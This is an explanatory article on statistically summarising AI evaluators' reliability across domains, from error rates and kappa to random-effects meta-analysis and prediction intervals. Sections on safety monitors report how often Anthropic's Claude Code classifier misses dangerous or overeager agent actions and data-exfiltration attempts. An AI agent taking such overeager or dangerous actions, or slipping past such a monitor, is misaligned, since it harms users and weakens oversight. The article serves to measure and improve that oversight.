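# Summarising the Reliability of AI Evaluators Across Different Domains

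## AI evaluators and what a single reliability score leaves out

An AI evaluator is an AI system that judges the output or behaviour of another AI system. It may mark an essay, pick the better of two answers, check a program against a list of requirements, or decide whether a software agent may run a command. Developers came to rely on AI evaluators because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which compare a text with a reference answer, work poorly on open-ended tasks.

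How often an AI evaluator makes mistakes varies by domain, which is any kind of task, subject, platform or setting in which testers measure reliability separately. The same evaluator can be good at judging mathematics and mediocre at judging computer code, though its developers may publish one score for both. Medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem with clinical trials that disagree, and their methods for combining such results, known as meta-analysis, also apply to evaluators.

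### Judges, reward models, graders and monitors

The most familiar evaluator is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that receives a piece of output with instructions for assessing it and returns a score, a preference or a written critique. Some judges grade one response at a time, while others compare two and name the better. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the main uses of these verdicts as comparing models, supplying rewards in training and filtering machine-written training data. A plain judge works only from the text it receives, so it cannot check whether a program runs or whether an agent saved a file. The survey covers a newer kind of judge that gathers evidence before its verdict by running code, opening files or looking up documents.

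A reward model is an evaluator whose scores are used to train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces several responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, so errors in the scores affect the finished model. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that scores from such models are comparable only within one prompt, so a score of −14.5 means nothing by itself. Their own reward models instead give a yes-or-no judgement on whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy of information.

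Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate responses, with no further training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests reward models in several domains, found that benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well they do this. It found that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning, because those results also depend on the training set-up.

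"Grader" usually means an evaluator that checks work against an answer key or a rubric, item by item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested LLMs in this role on research reports and the work of coding agents. Even advanced models made many errors on fine-grained rubric items, and weaker models were very sensitive to the prompt's wording.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring what the company's internal agents do. The layers are probes on a model's internal activations, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits as a way to measure its models' behaviour, so a monitor's errors can also mislead the company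 about that behaviour.

Some monitors only raise flags, but an evaluator becomes an overseer when its verdict decides which actions go ahead, which are blocked and which go to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an overseer in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, replacing a human who would click "approve". After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

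### Scoring an evaluator in one domain

In psychometrics, "reliability" means consistency. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees high, which is reliable in this sense. An AI judge that always preferred the first of two answers would also be perfectly consistent. Someone deciding whether to use an evaluator needs to know how reliable it is in the everyday sense, meaning how often its verdicts are right, and running it twice cannot measure that.

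Testers therefore need a gold label for each case, which is the verdict they treat as correct. It may come from an expert, a majority of annotators, a known answer, or whoever planted the fault. When the task is to separate bad outputs from acceptable ones, four counts describe the result. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from safety testing, in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rules. The results for judge A were as follows.

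| | Gold label: bad | Gold label: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 63 | 133 |
| Judge passes it | 20 | 784 |

The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of truly bad outputs that the evaluator flags, here 63 of 83 (76%). The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 133 of 917 (14.5%). Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate, or 85.5%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the gold label, here (63 + 784) / 1,000 = 84.7%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the catch rate and the specificity, or 81%.

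Judge A made 153 errors, giving it an accuracy of 84.7%. A hypothetical evaluator that missed all 83 violations and raised 70 false alarms would have the same accuracy but a catch rate of zero. One that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 91.7%. Collot and colleagues compared judge A with judge B, which caught 47 violations, raised 69 false alarms and had an accuracy of 89.5%. A tester choosing by accuracy would pick judge B over judge A and miss 16 more violations per thousand responses.

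Balanced accuracy favours judge A, by 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues recommend it for comparing how often different models misbehave. On average, the difference between two models' measured violation rates is the true difference times a multiplier, which is the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. A true difference of 10 points shrinks to about 6.1 points under judge A and 4.9 under judge B. The multiplier equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the judge with the higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference.

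That argument carries over less well to an overseer, because missing a database deletion and interrupting work needlessly do very different amounts of harm. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter that leans toward blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from about 92% to about 91%, while the share of dangerous actions that got through more than doubled. A summary of an overseer's reliability therefore has to report the two rates separately.

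Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the evaluator and the gold labels agree. If each kept its own proportions of "bad" and "acceptable" but the two were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on some cases by luck, and $p_e$ is that share. Judge A flags 19.6% of responses and the gold labels mark 8.3% as bad, so $p_e$ = 0.196 × 0.083 + 0.804 × 0.917 = 0.754. Kappa is then (0.847 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

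The correction matters most where guessing scores well. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges they ran on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. (Their raw figure leaves out the items that people had called ties.)

Kappa, like accuracy, depends on how common bad outputs are, which is a weakness when results come from several domains. Judge B's kappa in the safety example is 0.42, higher than judge A's. If half the responses had been bad, and each judge had kept its catch rate and false-alarm rate, judge A would have had the higher kappa, 0.61 to judge B's 0.49. An evaluator's kappa and accuracy can therefore differ between two domains even when its catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both.

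The quality of the gold labels also varies between domains. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on four datasets and estimated human agreement at a kappa of 0.92 on one and 0.56 on another. A judge's low score on the second dataset may be due as much to the labels as to the judge.

### Three ways to average

Results from several domains are usually averaged, and the average depends on how the domains are weighted. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, covers four domains. Wang and colleagues give the following results for one reward model, RewardAnything-8B-v1.

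| Domain | Test items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 76.7 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 90.3 |
| Code | 228 | 75.2 |
| Safety | 441 | 90.2 |

The model's developers reported an overall score of 86.4. This is the micro-average, which weights every test item equally, so mathematics counts four times as much as chat only because the benchmark has four times as many mathematics items. The macro-average, which weights every domain equally, is 83.1 and is the average meant to be used for RM-Bench. A traffic-weighted average weights each domain by its share of cases in the planned deployment. If a coding product's cases were 70% code, 20% chat and 5% each of the other domains, this average would be 77.0.

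Of the three averages, the traffic-weighted one best predicts how many verdicts will be wrong in use, provided that the accuracy figures hold there. But a rare domain barely affects it, however serious the errors in that domain are. All three averages are higher than the figure for code.

### Noise within a domain, differences between domains

An AI evaluator's results differ between domains for two reasons. The first is sampling noise, because each result is based on a limited number of cases and would change with another sample of the same kind. The evaluator may also really be better in some domains than others.

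Sampling noise alone can make an evaluator seem more reliable in some domains than in others. Suppose an evaluator's true catch rate is 80% in every domain, and testers measure it in ten domains with 100 bad outputs each. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured from $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 4 percentage points here. The highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 12 points, even though the true rates are identical.

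The variance of the observed results is roughly the variance of the true values plus the average squared standard error, so subtracting the average squared standard error gives an estimate of the true variance. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this method for the spread of ability among AI models, and it works the same way for domains. If the ten measured catch rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance would be 100, of which noise accounts for 16. The remaining 84 corresponds to real differences with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

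For a catch rate, the $n$ in the formula is the number of bad outputs, which is often small even when the test is large. Judge A's catch rate is based on 83 bad outputs and has a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for its false-alarm rate, which is based on 917 good outputs.

The measured miss rate of Anthropic's classifier depends on the test set, and a small test set leaves it uncertain. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that an employee had refused when the agent proposed them or that someone had flagged afterwards, with a 95% interval (Wilson's method) from about 9% to 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, with an interval from about 4% to 7%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is very probably real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later version let through 11% of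 1,053 staged dangerous commands.

Adding more cases reduces only the sampling error. A million synthetic attempts would measure the miss rate on synthetic attempts very precisely, but would leave the miss rate on real overeager actions about as uncertain as before.

### Four questions behind one score

Two hypothetical evaluators are each tested in ten domains, with enough cases that noise hardly matters. One catches 85% of bad outputs in every domain, while the other catches 90% in nine domains and 40% in the tenth, so both have a macro-average of 85%.

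The two evaluators have the same average reliability. With real data, this average is estimated using a random-effects model, which treats the true reliability in each domain as a draw from a common distribution. The estimated mean of that distribution is called the pooled mean, and a confidence interval shows its uncertainty.

*How much does its reliability vary?* The same model estimates the variance between domains, τ² (tau-squared), after removing sampling noise. The square root of τ² is the standard deviation between domains, which is zero for the first evaluator and about 15 percentage points for the second. A related statistic, I-squared, gives the share of the observed variation that is not noise.

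An 85% catch rate is a sensible forecast of how the first evaluator will do in the next domain, but a poor one for the second, which has not had that catch rate in any domain tested so far. The relevant calculation is a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the true reliability in one new domain of the same kind. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests the evaluator will do better or worse in the new domain than in the old ones.

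No summary of the whole distribution can replace the result and interval for the worst known domain. An overseer that catches 40% of dangerous actions in that domain lets the other 60% go ahead, and good results in nine other domains don't protect the people who work in it. When there are few cases, though, the lowest result tends to be too low, because bad luck helped make it the lowest. Partial pooling corrects for this by moving each domain's result toward the pooled mean, and it moves results further when they are based on less data. But it can also make an overseer look better than it is in a domain where it really does fail.

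## Pooling reliability across domains with a random-effects model

To estimate an evaluator's average reliability and how much it varies across domains, we must first choose which number to combine from each domain. Some of the obvious choices are unsuitable.

### What to pool

Psychometrics has several reliability coefficients that need no gold labels, which makes them cheap to calculate in every domain. One is KR-20 (Kuder–Richardson formula 20), a measure of internal consistency for tests with right-or-wrong items. For a judge that marks responses against a checklist of $K$ yes-or-no elements, it is

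$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of responses that the judge credits with element $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the responses' total scores. The coefficient is high when responses that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others as well.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether KR-20 describes the judge at all. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and controlled which of ten checklist elements each answer contained, so the gold labels had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of the elements wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold labels, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same coefficient.

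The match was partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The underlying problem is that the formula has terms for responses and checklist elements but none for the judge. In Zhu's simulations, making the answers more unequal in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the error rate stayed at 4.72%. If KR-20 is higher in mathematics than in code, the only reason may be that the mathematics answers varied more in quality. In that case, pooling the two figures would average a property of the test items rather than the judge's reliability.

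Error rates against gold labels describe the judge. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Treating a missing element as the fault to be found gives a catch rate of 89.6% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The model should pool these rates. They also depend on how hard a domain's cases are, but those differences in difficulty lead to real differences in how well the evaluator performs.

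### The logit scale

Pooling raw percentages causes trouble near the ends of the scale. An evaluator that catches 29 of 30 bad outputs has a measured catch rate of 96.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, and the usual 95% interval would run up to 103%. Analysts therefore usually convert each rate $p$ to its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20, 95% has 2.94 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 90% to 95% halves the misses and is as big a step on this scale as going from 50% to 68%. Logits have no upper or lower limit. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts a logit $x$ back to a rate.

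If an evaluator catches $e$ of $n$ bad outputs in a domain, the observed logit and its sampling variance are

$$y = \ln\frac{e}{n-e}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{e} + \frac{1}{n-e}$$

For 190 caught out of 200, $y$ is 2.94 and $v$ is 0.105.

The variance formula assumes that the cases are independent, and for AI evaluators they often aren't. For example, 46 of the judge's 85 errors came from just three of the 13 questions that Zhu could score. When errors cluster like this, $v$ comes out too small, and the leftover noise will be counted in the pooled analysis as a real difference between domains. To account for this, Zhu calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions instead of single verdicts. Testers can get a better $v$ for each domain in the same way.

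Some analysts use arcsine transformations instead, because their variance depends only on $n$. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, advise against using these for pooling because the results are hard to interpret. Converting the most popular version back to a percentage also requires choosing an "overall sample size" that has no clear definition.

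### One true rate or many

The common-effect model, often called the fixed-effect model, supposes that the evaluator has the same true logit $\mu$ in every domain. Observed results then differ only through sampling noise:

$$y_i \sim N(\mu, v_i)$$

The random-effects model gives each domain $i$ its own true value, $\theta_i$, and treats those values as draws from a common distribution:

$$y_i \mid \theta_i \sim N(\theta_i, v_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

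The first part describes how a measured result varies around the true value for its domain. The second describes how the true values vary around the centre $\mu$, with between-domain variance $\tau^2$. The total variance of $y_i$ is therefore $v_i + \tau^2$. If $\tau^2$ is zero, the random-effects model reduces to the common-effect model.

*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (Brini and Leung, 2026), a tutorial for medical researchers, treats the choice between the common-effect and random-effects models as conceptual. It accepts the common-effect model where several hospitals follow an identical protocol with the same kind of patients. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator would be random splits of a single benchmark, judged with the same prompt. Chat, code and mathematics are different kinds of work, and we have no good reason to expect exactly the same catch rate in all of them,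 so the random-effects model is the natural starting point.

Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) argue in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* that a random-effects model needs only exchangeability, the judgement that nobody could say beforehand which domains would have higher true values. This is their answer to the common objection that benchmark designers choose test domains for convenience or interest rather than at random. Exchangeability fails if testers already expect the evaluator to do worse on, say, long agent transcripts than on short answers. They can then add transcript length to the model as an explanatory variable and assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences.

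### Eight domains, worked through

Suppose testers give an evaluator 200 bad outputs in each of eight domains. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show how much each domain counts toward the pooled mean under the two models.

| Domain | Caught | Catch rate (%) | Logit $y$ | Variance $v$ | Common-effect weight (%) | Random-effects weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 95 | 2.94 | 0.105 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
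| 2 | 188 | 94 | 2.75 | 0.089 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 186 | 93 | 2.59 | 0.077 | 8.0 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 184 | 92 | 2.44 | 0.068 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 180 | 90 | 2.20 | 0.056 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 176 | 88 | 1.99 | 0.047 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 170 | 85 | 1.73 | 0.039 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| 8 | 110 | 55 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 30.4 | 12.9 |

The evaluator catches 1,384 of 1,600 bad outputs, so the raw mean is 86.5%.

The calculation begins with the common-effect estimate, a weighted average in which each domain's weight is $w_i = 1/v_i$:

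$$\hat\mu_{CE} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i} = 1.63$$

That converts back to a catch rate of 83.6%. Next comes Cochran's $Q$, which adds up the squared distances from this estimate, each divided by its sampling variance:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\mu_{CE})^2 \approx 162$$

If noise were the only source of variation, $Q$ would average $k - 1$, where $k$ is the number of domains. With eight domains, that average is 7, and $Q$ would exceed 14.1 only one time in twenty. The observed $Q$ is 162, of which the eighth domain contributes 101.

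$I^2$ is the share of $Q$ in excess of what noise would produce:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q} = \frac{155.2}{162.2} \approx 96\%$$

The same excess gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. Under the random-effects model, the expected value of $Q$ is $(k-1) + C\tau^2$, where $C = \sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i$. The method of DerSimonian and Laird sets the observed $Q$ equal to this expected value and solves for $\tau^2$. In the example $C$ is 135.1, so

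$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{C} = \frac{155.2}{135.1} \approx 1.15$$

If $Q$ is smaller than $k - 1$, the method sets $\hat\tau^2$ to zero, and so does the formula for $I^2$.

The final step repeats the weighted average with new weights, $w_i^* = 1/(v_i + \hat\tau^2)$:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i^* y_i}{\sum w_i^*} = 2.09, \qquad SE(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^*}} = 0.389$$

The pooled mean is therefore about 89%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from $2.09 - 1.96 \times 0.389$ to $2.09 + 1.96 \times 0.389$, which converts to about 79% to 95%.

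The pooled mean is higher than the raw mean of 86.5% because $\hat\mu$ is the centre of the distribution of logits, and converting it back gives the estimated median of the domains' true catch rates, 89%. The average rate is lower because the weak domains are further from the median, in percentage points, than the strong ones. It is about 85% if the logits are normally distributed with this centre and spread. Someone estimating how many bad outputs will get through across many such domains needs the average.

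The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the centre only, and it narrows as testers add domains, even if the domains go on differing as much as before. With 80 domains showing the same pattern of results, it would run from about 86% to 91%, although one domain in eight would still have a measured catch rate of 55%. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with two sets of studies that have identical pooled means and standard errors. One is a real set of eight trials that agree with each other, while the other is an invented set of 80 studies with wildly scattered results. (A prediction interval, unlike a confidence interval, does take in the spread.)

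### Why common-effect weights favour the worst domain

All eight domains have the same number of cases, but under the common-effect model the domain with the lowest catch rate gets 30% of the weight and the one with the highest gets 6%. On the logit scale, the weight $1/v$ equals $np(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50%. When the catch rate is close to 100%, the logit is imprecise because it depends on a handful of misses. Missing 5 outputs in the first domain instead of 10 would have raised the evaluator's catch rate by only 2.5 points, but its logit from 2.94 to 3.66.

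A failing domain gets extra weight here because of the logit scale, not as a deliberate precaution. The variance of a raw percentage is $p(1-p)/n$, so pooling raw percentages instead gives the best domain five times the weight of the worst. This raises the common-effect estimate from 83.6% to 90.5%. The estimates differ so much because the common-effect model assumes a single true rate, which these data do not have.

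Weights that depend on the results can also bias the estimate when the common-effect model is true. Jackson and White (2018), in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, point out that the logit and its variance come from the same counts, so a chance miss changes both the result and its weight. The problem shrinks as $\tau^2$ grows, because adding a larger $\tau^2$ to every $v_i$ makes the weights more alike. In the example, $\hat\tau^2$ is at least ten times the largest sampling variance, and the random-effects weights all lie between 12% and 13%.

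Because the weights are nearly equal, the pooled mean is close to a plain average of the eight logits, and collecting many more cases in one domain will hardly increase that domain's influence.

### Why I-squared does not measure the range

An $I^2$ of 96% sounds like a statement that the evaluator's reliability varies enormously, but it is only a proportion, and it depends on how much noise there is as well as on how much the domains differ. It can be written roughly as

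$$I^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is a typical sampling variance. Larger tests reduce $s^2$ and push $I^2$ toward 100%, whatever the value of $\tau^2$.

A second invented evaluator judges 20,000 bad outputs in each of eight domains and catches 94.0, 94.3, 94.6, 94.9, 95.1, 95.4, 95.7 and 96.0% of them. Its $Q$ is about 139 and its $I^2$ is 95%, almost the same as for the first evaluator, whose catch rates ran from 55% to 95%. But the between-domain standard deviation $\tau$ is very different, at 1.07 on the logit scale for the first evaluator and 0.14 for the second. One standard deviation either side of the centre covers catch rates from 73% to 96% for the first evaluator and from 94% to 96% for the second.

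Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, showed the effect with 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated larger versions of the trials with the underlying $\tau^2$ fixed. At 64 times the original precision, $I^2$ rose from 18.6% to 96.0%, while the estimates of $\tau^2$ varied without a trend. They advise deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter in practice and comparing $\tau$ with that.

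This matters more for AI evaluators than for drugs, because a test case costs much less than a patient. A team that generates thousands of synthetic cases per domain will almost always get a high $I^2$, while a team with 30 cases per domain may get a low one even if the evaluator fails in some domain. A cut-off such as "over 50% is substantial" would mostly separate the two teams by how many cases they tested. Reviewers in other fields often leave out $\tau$ and $\tau^2$, which are more useful. Only 26% of the meta-analyses in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* reported either one.

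### Better estimates of the spread and the interval

The DerSimonian–Laird method needs no special software, which helped make it the standard choice. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, found 16 ways of estimating $\tau^2$ and reported that DerSimonian–Laird can seriously underestimate $\tau^2$ when the true value is large.

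Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) looks for the value of $\tau^2$ that best fits the scatter of the results, allowing for the fact that $\mu$ comes from the same data. The solution satisfies

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum w_i^{*2}\left[(y_i-\hat\mu)^2 - v_i\right]}{\sum w_i^{*2}} + \frac{1}{\sum w_i^*}$$

The first term is the average, across domains, of the squared distance from the pooled mean minus the sampling variance. The second term corrects for $\hat\mu$ being slightly too close to the data because it was fitted to them. The weights depend on $\tau^2$, so software starts with a guess for $\tau^2$ and recalculates until the estimate stops changing.

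In the eight-domain example, REML gives a $\tau^2$ of about 0.73, well below the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of 1.15. DerSimonian–Laird calculates $Q$ with the common-effect weights, so the eighth domain, which is both the furthest from the rest and the most heavily weighted, dominates the result. REML weights the domains almost equally. DerSimonian–Laird is usually criticised for giving too small a value, and this example differs because its outlier lies near 50%.

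Langan et al. (2018) compared the estimators in simulations and recommend REML. Until 2024, DerSimonian–Laird was the only random-effects option in RevMan, the review software of the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, according to Cochrane's *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*. Cochrane now recommends REML as the default. Veroniki and colleagues also favour the Paule–Mandel method, which chooses $\tau^2$ so that a version of $Q$ calculated with the random-effects weights equals $k - 1$. This method gives about 0.71 in the example.

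No method can estimate a variance well from eight domains. The Q-profile confidence interval for $\tau^2$, which contains every value consistent with the observed scatter, runs from about 0.3 to 3.1 here. Langan et al. warn against using estimates of $\tau^2$ to gauge spread when there are few studies. Tests of AI evaluators often cover only four to ten domains, so the warning applies to most of them.

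The ordinary confidence interval for the pooled mean ignores this uncertainty and treats $\hat\tau^2$ as the true value. The Hartung–Knapp correction (also called Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman) makes two changes. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the results,

$$SE_{HK}^2 = \frac{\sum w_i^*(y_i-\hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum w_i^*}$$

and it replaces the multiplier 1.96 with one from Student's $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For eight domains that multiplier is 2.36.

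| Method, eight-domain example | $\tau^2$ | Pooled mean (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | 0 (assumed) | 83.6 | 81.3 to 85.6 |
| DerSimonian–Laird, ordinary interval | 1.15 | 89.0 | 79.1 to 94.5 |
| DerSimonian–Laird, Hartung–Knapp | 1.15 | 89.0 | 79.6 to 94.4 |
| REML, ordinary interval | 0.73 | 88.9 | 81.2 to 93.7 |
| REML, Hartung–Knapp | 0.73 | 88.9 | 79.4 to 94.4 |

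The ordinary interval changes noticeably with the estimate of $\tau^2$, while the Hartung–Knapp interval hardly changes. Langan et al. found the same in their simulations, and the Hartung–Knapp interval contained the true mean close to 95% of the time under most conditions. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, conclude that it considerably outperforms the standard method. Brini and Leung recommend Hartung–Knapp as the primary approach, especially when studies are few or differ a lot.

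If a few domains happen to give very similar results, the observed scatter is tiny and the corrected interval can be narrower than the ordinary one. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a modified version of the correction designed to prevent this. In the eight-domain example, the modification makes almost no difference. With only two domains, the $t$ multiplier is 12.7 and the interval will usually be too wide to be useful, which reflects how little two domains can show about a wider set.

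Even with these refinements, the model assumes that the true values are normally distributed. Jackson and White note that large samples justify a normal distribution for the noise within each study, but not for differences between studies. They consider normality between studies especially doubtful when there are outliers, and the eighth domain is an outlier, lying 2.2 standard deviations below the centre under REML. The pooled mean is fairly robust to the choice of distribution, so the assumption is riskiest for statements about individual domains, especially new ones.

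### When the counts are small

The calculations so far treat each observed logit as roughly normal, with a known variance. Neither assumption holds when there are few bad outputs or when the evaluator catches nearly all of them. If it catches all of them, the logit is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to both the caught and the missed counts. This lowers perfect scores, especially in the smallest tests. For example, 3 out of 3 becomes 87.5%, and 12 out of 12 becomes 96.2%.

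The binomial-normal model avoids this by using the counts directly:

$$e_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, p_i), \qquad \text{logit}(p_i) \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Only the description of noise within a domain has changed. There is no $v_i$ to estimate, so a result is not correlated with its weight, and a domain with no misses needs no adjustment. Statisticians call this model a generalised linear mixed model, or random-effects logistic regression, and common statistical packages can fit it.

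Lin and Xu recommend this model, or a Bayesian equivalent, for pooling proportions in general. The case for using it is strong for an overseer because real dangerous actions are scarce. For example, the miss rate of Anthropic's command classifier on real actions is based on about nine misses. The simpler method is a reasonable approximation when each domain has 200 bad outputs and at least ten misses, as in the worked example.

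The drawback is that the fitting procedure may fail to converge, which Lin and Xu warn can happen with fewer than about ten studies or ten events. The two-step method will still produce an estimate in that situation, but they caution that it may be badly biased. Difficulty fitting the better model is therefore a sign that the data are sparse.

### Pooling catch rate and false-alarm rate together

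An evaluator can miss bad outputs or flag acceptable ones, and the rates of these two errors are linked. Most evaluators produce a score and flag an output when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad outputs but also flags more acceptable ones. A judge that only answers yes or no has no visible threshold, but telling it to flag anything doubtful is likely to have the same effect.

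Suppose an evaluator has a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20% in one domain, and rates of 80% and 5% in another. Pooling each rate separately would show that both vary, but not that the evaluator is equally good at telling bad outputs from acceptable ones in the two domains. One measure of that ability is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of flagging a bad output divided by the odds of flagging an acceptable one, which is 76 in both domains. The evaluator just flags outputs more readily in the first domain, and a developer could correct that by adjusting the threshold. In a third domain with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the odds ratio is 16, and moving the threshold could only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

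The bivariate model keeps the two rates together. Each domain has a true logit catch rate $\theta_i^C$ and a true logit false-alarm rate $\theta_i^F$, which come from a joint normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_i^C\\ \theta_i^F\end{pmatrix} \sim N\left(\begin{pmatrix}\mu_C\\ \mu_F\end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix}\tau_C^2 & \rho\,\tau_C\tau_F\\ \rho\,\tau_C\tau_F & \tau_F^2\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

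The five quantities to estimate are two pooled means, two between-domain variances and the correlation $\rho$. If domains differ mainly in the evaluator's effective threshold, the two rates rise and fall together and $\rho$ is positive. If they differ mainly in difficulty, the evaluator will tend to catch less and raise more false alarms in the harder domains, and $\rho$ is negative. The sign of $\rho$ is therefore a clue to whether new thresholds would help.

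Medical researchers developed the model for diagnostic tests, where sensitivity and specificity have the same relationship. Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015) tested the model on small collections of studies in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*. They recommend the binomial version, especially for sparse data, but five quantities are a lot to estimate from a few domains. The model failed to fit a real set of seven studies of CT scans for appendicitis, four of which had reported no false alarms. In simulations with 5, 10 or 20 studies, a mathematically equivalent model often estimated the correlation as exactly +1 or −1, which usually means the data contain too little information about it.

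Their fallback is to set the correlation to zero, which leaves two separate binomial-normal models, one for each rate. In their simulations, this generally gave sound pooled means when studies differed, but separate models can't show which combinations of the two rates are likely to occur together. A tester with five or six domains will probably have to accept that limitation, but can still plot each domain's catch rate against its false-alarm rate to see whether the two rise together.

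## Predicting reliability in a domain not yet tested

Developers often deploy an evaluator in a domain where nobody has tested it. The pooled mean is the natural guess for its catch rate there, but in the eight-domain example one domain had a catch rate of 55% when the pooled mean was 89%. A 95% prediction interval gives a plausible range for the true rate in the new domain.

### Deriving the interval

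Call the new domain's true logit catch rate $\theta_{new}$. The new domain may lie some way from the centre of the distribution, and the estimate of the centre may itself be off. Under the random-effects model,

$$\theta_{new} \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad \hat\mu \sim N(\mu, SE^2)$$

Data from the new domain played no part in $\hat\mu$, so the two errors are independent and their variances add:

$$\theta_{new} - \hat\mu \sim N(0,\ \tau^2 + SE^2)$$

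If testers knew $\tau^2$, they could go 1.96 standard deviations either side of $\hat\mu$. In practice they have only an estimate, usually from a handful of domains. Higgins and colleagues therefore replaced the normal distribution with the wider $t$ distribution with $k-2$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of domains:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

In the eight-domain example, the DerSimonian–Laird method gave $\hat\mu$ = 2.09, $\hat\tau^2$ = 1.15 and $SE$ = 0.389. The square root of $\hat\tau^2 + SE^2$ is 1.14, and the multiplier for six degrees of freedom is 2.45. The prediction interval therefore runs from −0.70 to 4.88 on the logit scale, or catch rates from about 33% to 99%. The confidence interval for the pooled mean was narrower, from 79% to 95%. With the smaller REML estimate of $\tau^2$, the prediction interval starts at about 46% instead of 33%.

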